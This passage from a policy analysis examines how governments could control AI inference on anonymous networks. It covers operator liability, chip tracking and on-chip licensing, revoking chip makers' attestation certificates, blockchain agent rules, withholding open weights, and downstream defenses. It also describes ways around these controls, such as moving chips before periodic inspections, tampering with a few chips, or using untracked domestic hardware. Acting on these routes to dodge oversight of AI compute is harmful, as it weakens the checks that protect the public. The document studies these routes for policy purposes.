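Gateways are the easiest target. The Samourai case suggests that a government can act against whoever runs the central server, even if that person never holds what customers want to keep private. To do the same to a gateway for running inference, a government would first need a law that covers inference. Gateways that accept payments for other companies may already fall under money-transmission rules, depending on how they handle the funds, but a violation of those rules would not depend on what users asked the model.

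Sanctions could reach more of a network than *Van Loon* might suggest. The Treasury could sanction a foreign company that runs a coordinator, along with its servers and bank accounts, and Americans would have to stop dealing with it. Published weights are harder to sanction because their developer, even if it owns the copyright, cannot keep anyone from using a copy. The Fifth Circuit had the same concern in *Van Loon*. The 1977 law also exempts "informational materials" from much of the president's power, and no court has decided whether weights qualify.

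A node operator's liability depends largely on what the operator knows. The US Supreme Court has interpreted aiding and abetting narrowly. It ruled in 2023 that social media companies were not liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their ordinary services, and in 2025 that Mexico had not shown that American gun makers assisted illegal sales. An operator who rents out a sealed machine to anyone would have a similar defense, unless the operator advertised it on a crime forum, as Hill did with Samourai.

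The Dutch theory is the greatest threat to people who only write software. The court condemned a tool that combined strong anonymity with no means of identification, control or investigation, and a sealed network without a misuse filter fits that description. But the court convicted Pertsev because the mixer itself did the laundering. A model that explains a software flaw has not broken into anything, so the theory would better fit an agent that carries out the break-in. If Pertsev wins his appeal because he could not change the pools, developers of inference software will have a reason to give up control as early as possible, whereas a loss would give them a reason to build in an off switch before they publish.

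## Controls that do not depend on watching inference

Misuse monitoring and customer checks need someone in the network who can see a request or knows who sent it. A government can also act without reading prompts. Before inference, it can act on the chips, on the keys that chip makers use to vouch for sealed machines, or on a developer's decision to publish weights. It can also act afterward, where the harm would happen.

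### Tracking chips and switching them off

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware controls by how close they are to use. A "near-term" control needs engineering work but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only an idea. The last column of the table is inferred from how each control works and isn't part of Ansari's ratings.

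| Control | Rating | Likely effect on an anonymous inference network |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses | Usable now | Make new machines scarcer in some countries |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Near-term | Could identify operators of large machines |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Show where a chip is, but not what it runs |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Shows how much a chip works, but not for whom |
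| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Could stop a known operator's machine |
| On-chip limits on links between chips | Speculative | Very little, since a few chips can hold a model |

A software location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip's key can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so

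distance in kilometers ≤ 300 × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

A chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometers of the server. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without copying the chip's key. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for less than $1 million over several years.

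Congress is close to requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, and two other bills to the annual defense bill, removing the last obstacle to including them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the three was law by December 4.

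Tracking chips is probably feasible, although the chip industry's trade group called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

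Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the checks would use security features the chips already have, and that prototypes work. This is a good answer for a check that only times a chip's reply, but not for a remote off-switch, because anyone who stole the means of operating it might disable whole data centers.

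The Chip Security Act may also be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand.

For anonymous inference, the bigger problem is that the bill covers only some chips. The March version applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore seems to exclude chips that never leave the United States and chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners. An operator in Ohio could run a sealed server for strangers without any location check. Someone in an approved country could run the same kind of server and pass every check, because the check doesn't show what the chip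 is running.

The stock of hardware already sold is large. The restricted chips that SemiAnalysis counted in China are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. At five cards per copy, 1 percent of them could hold 2,400 copies of GLM-5.3. These chips will take years to fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

On-chip limits would go further than tracking. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, a chip contains about 10,000 tiny security blocks, which take up half a percent of an H100's transistors in total. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. If the owner doesn't get a new license before the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working. Officials could refuse to renew the license of an operator who ignores an order, without reading anyone's prompts.

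A milder proposal would cut unlicensed chips to 1 percent of their normal performance. A server that normally generates 50 tokens per second would then take nearly three hours to produce a 5,000-token answer, assuming its speed fell in proportion. This would ruin an inference business, but someone who needed only one answer could wait.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If chip makers started now, the controls would be widespread between about mid-2032 and late 2034.

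Owners could also tamper with the chips. Ansari argues that on-chip controls don't have to be unbreakable, because even a state couldn't physically alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors might notice the damage. This argument is persuasive for training, which takes thousands of chips, but less so for inference, because a laboratory that altered five chips could run GLM-5.3 on them.

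Many governments would also refuse to depend on chips that Washington could switch off. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction to the three bills in July, none of which includes an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Ansari also cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival country's own chip industry, which would leave fewer chips under anyone else's control.

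### Whether AI chips are different from other computers

Milton Mueller, who doubts that "AI" names something anyone can govern, has a more basic objection to chip controls. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". The machines that run models also do other work, and networks let machines anywhere share a job. A government that wanted to control AI as a general capability would therefore have to control all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature.

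The largest models need rare, traceable hardware, even if any computer could in principle run a model. Advanced AI chips are a tiny fraction of all chips, so a government can track them without tracking every laptop. A registry could start with a short list of suppliers, because as of 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world made the advanced types of chips that AI uses.

This reply works well for a training run on 20,000 H100s. It works less well for a server with five or 18 of them, which could sit in an ordinary office, and hardly at all for a model that fits on a gaming card or a high-memory Mac. Models that fit on one consumer card have tended to match the frontier within about a year, so Mueller's objection is weak when a new capability appears and gets stronger over the following months. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier training runs could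 also become hard to detect within a decade.

### When a hardware control can replace an inference control

In September 2026 Ansari examined when controls on chips can make up for a government's inability to monitor inference, by matching twenty inference controls with the twenty hardware controls from the earlier survey.

- Nine do much the same job at either stage. For example, a provider can identify the customer who rents a training cluster or the customer who sends prompts.
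- Three need a hardware control underneath them. A rule that a model may run only in certain countries depends on knowing where the chips are.
- One has the same aim as its hardware counterpart but needs different mathematics. A proof that a training run happened as claimed relies on records of that run, which don't exist for a single answer.
- Seven, including output filters, have no hardware counterpart.

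For the first nine, Ansari proposes a "conditional substitution principle", under which a rule applied only at training gives about as much coverage as one applied only at inference if two conditions hold. The targeted activity must happen mostly at the stage where the rule applies, and people must have only a limited ability to substitute training and inference computation for each other.

Neither condition holds for open-weight models on anonymous networks, so the nine controls are no longer interchangeable. The misuse happens at inference, after training has ended, and users can get more from a model by letting it try a task many times. Officials who checked identities at a training cluster would learn that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which they already know, but nothing about a hacker who downloads it.

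Ansari concludes that hardware controls become more important when the conditions fail, because both training and inference need chips. For open weights on a private machine, Ansari sees them as the only fallback. The need for chips doesn't make hardware controls a substitute for inference controls, however. A location check, for example, can't distinguish a hacker from a student in the same city. Ansari's conclusion also rests on categories Ansari assigned, and nobody has tested it against actual cases of misuse.

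### Chip makers' signing keys

Chip makers also hold the signing keys that sealed networks depend on. Hu and Rong see these companies as part of a small group that gains power as networks decentralize and is often less democratically accountable than a regulator.

A chip maker could stop vouching for a particular machine by revoking its certificate. Customers' software would then reject the machine if it checks for revoked certificates. The machine could still run models, but customers would no longer have proof that its owner can't read their prompts. Some would leave, and the rest would have to trust an owner they don't know.

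Refusing to certify a *use* is much harder. An attestation contains the fingerprint of the software, which is the same whether a clinic or a criminal is sending prompts. A software blocklist wouldn't work either, because even a small change to the code produces a new fingerprint. The chip maker would need a list of approved software instead, and every bank, hospital and messaging company that uses sealed hardware would have to submit each update for approval.

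Even if a company could do this, it has good reasons not to choose the rules alone. Its sealed hardware also protects lawful secrets, and the government of each country where it sells chips might demand its own list of forbidden uses. Customers could respond by buying from a competitor in another country.

A narrower power is easier to defend. A court could order a chip maker to revoke one machine's certificate after investigators showed that its operator was knowingly helping criminals or had ignored an order to stop running a model. The law would set the criteria, and the operator could appeal. Unlike the Clipper chip, this would give nobody a way to decrypt anything. Investigators would still have to identify the machine, which is easier on a network such as Darkbloom, whose Macs sign their responses. The power would work slowly, against one machine at a time, and only on networks whose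 customers care about the seal.

### Rules written into the network

Hu and Rong would put the rules in the software that runs the network, because software can make a forbidden transaction fail even when the law has nobody to compel. They discuss two draft standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, which could work together roughly like this:

1. An agent registers an identity in a public list. The identity can be a cryptographic key, so the agent's owner can remain anonymous.
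2. Other participants add records of the agent's reputation and of checks on its work.
3. A customer who wants to hire the agent locks up the payment in a program on the blockchain. An optional rule can refuse the payment if the agent's reputation is too low.
4. The program releases the money only after an evaluator approves the work.

An agent that breaks the rules doesn't get paid, even if nobody knows who owns it. But an evaluator might check only that the agent did what the customer asked. If the customer asked for malware, working malware would pass. The standards would prevent harm only if the evaluator also had to check for harm, which would require seeing the work.

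Hu and Rong set four conditions for rules of this kind. Legitimacy means that some accepted process must give the designers authority to make rules for everyone else. Contestability means that people can challenge the rules and get them changed. Transparency requires both published code and an explanation that ordinary people can understand. Non-domination means that nobody can use control over the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others.

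Existing networks would have trouble meeting these conditions. Stake in Bittensor, for example, is so concentrated that a vote weighted by stake would let a few anonymous holders make the rules. Contestability creates a different problem for Hu and Rong's argument, because a network whose rules can be changed needs a process for changing them, and a government can put pressure on whoever runs that process. A network that meets the four conditions is therefore easier to govern by ordinary law than the networks that most worry Hu and Rong.

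It is also unclear which networks would adopt the rules. A network that wants business customers might, since companies prefer suppliers that won't get them into legal trouble, but its competitors could copy the software and leave the rules out. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents may move to more permissive networks but think this is easier to manage than chasing anonymous users, because relatively few people build the underlying systems.

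An agent that sells services for years would plausibly stay on a network with rules built into its software, since it would lose its reputation and many of its customers by moving. But someone who wants a single answer has no reputation to lose. Such rules could therefore make the main networks more respectable without much affecting the people who most want to avoid the rules.

### The decision to publish weights

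No network can run a model without its weights, and a few developers supply most of the weights that these networks use. Chinese labs are dominant on Phala. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in testing can delay publishing the weights, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and ban people. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This probably works better for specialized biology than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

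Withholding model weights works only before they are published, and one developer who publishes anyway can undermine it. Many would because, as Hu and Rong describe, companies that can't match the largest labs' computing budgets publish weights to attract outside developers. An American or European rule has little direct power over a Chinese lab. Withholding weights would also hurt researchers and poorer countries that rely on them.

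Governments would gain more from an agreement that covered both American and Chinese developers than from persuading the Chinese labs alone. If no Chinese lab had published its weights, networks could still have used the best American open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, that would have put them at most 84 days further behind the frontier on December 3.

Such an agreement could delay the release of open weights only for models that show a specific dangerous ability in tests, and developers could go on publishing the rest. So few labs are near the frontier that the talks would be manageable, but each lab would be tempted to publish first and take the others' users. Officials would also have trouble telling whether a lab had tested its model honestly.

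### How much time compute limits buy

A delay is useful only if people use the time to prepare. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make the best-known case that such a period exists. In outline:

1. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level, so more people can afford it over time.
2. The same improvements let large developers get more from their much bigger budgets, so they usually reach a new capability first.
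3. For a while, only large developers have that capability.
4. Governments can watch those few developers, learn about the danger early and prepare defenses before the capability spreads.

If the cost of training to a given level falls fourfold each year, roughly the rate that CNAS forecast, then the lead over a group with a smaller budget is

years = log(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ log(4)

A developer with 100 times a smaller group's budget would lead it by about 3.3 years if the group had to train its own model. Once another developer publishes comparable weights, the group only has to download them, so the time to prepare is the lag between the leading models and open-weight models. AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking in July 2026, but theft of the leading model could leave no time to prepare.

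Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by warning them before releasing a model. Compute limits can also give defenders more time, but only if they slow the developers who are behind the leaders, as export controls on chips aim to do. A cap on the largest training runs would mainly slow the leaders. That would postpone the danger, but it might also let followers catch up and so give defenders less warning.

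### Defense where the harm would occur

For hacking, preparation mostly means finding and fixing flaws in software. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders can fix 20 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month. After four months, 41 percent would be left (0.8^4), and after seven months, 21 percent (0.8^7). The three extra months would roughly halve the remaining flaws but not eliminate them, and new code would add more in the meantime.

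A fix also has to reach the computers that need it. Software makers could prevent attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox by delivering each fix as soon as they published it, which is feasible for a browser that updates itself. Hospital equipment and factory machines are harder to update, because their owners may have to test an update first or stop work to install it, and some manufacturers no longer provide updates.

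Fixing software flaws protects against models running on any machine, including a home computer with stolen weights. The main drawback is that defenders have to protect many systems, while an attacker needs only one way in. AI helps defenders too, since a program's owner can search it for flaws with the same models that attackers use, often with better access to the code. Large companies with money and staff will probably have the advantage, and small organizations will depend on their software makers and cloud providers.

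For biological weapons, defenders can act when someone buys the materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They can do this without knowing whether a model was involved. But screening is voluntary in many places, so a customer can look for a company that doesn't do it. Software may also miss a harmful sequence unlike any on its list, and some laboratories can make DNA in-house.

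Governments could require all DNA suppliers to screen orders, and require the makers of DNA synthesis machines to build screening in. This would need cooperation between countries, since customers can order from abroad. Even so, DNA suppliers and machine makers are registered businesses that ship physical goods, so they are much easier to find than someone running a downloaded model.
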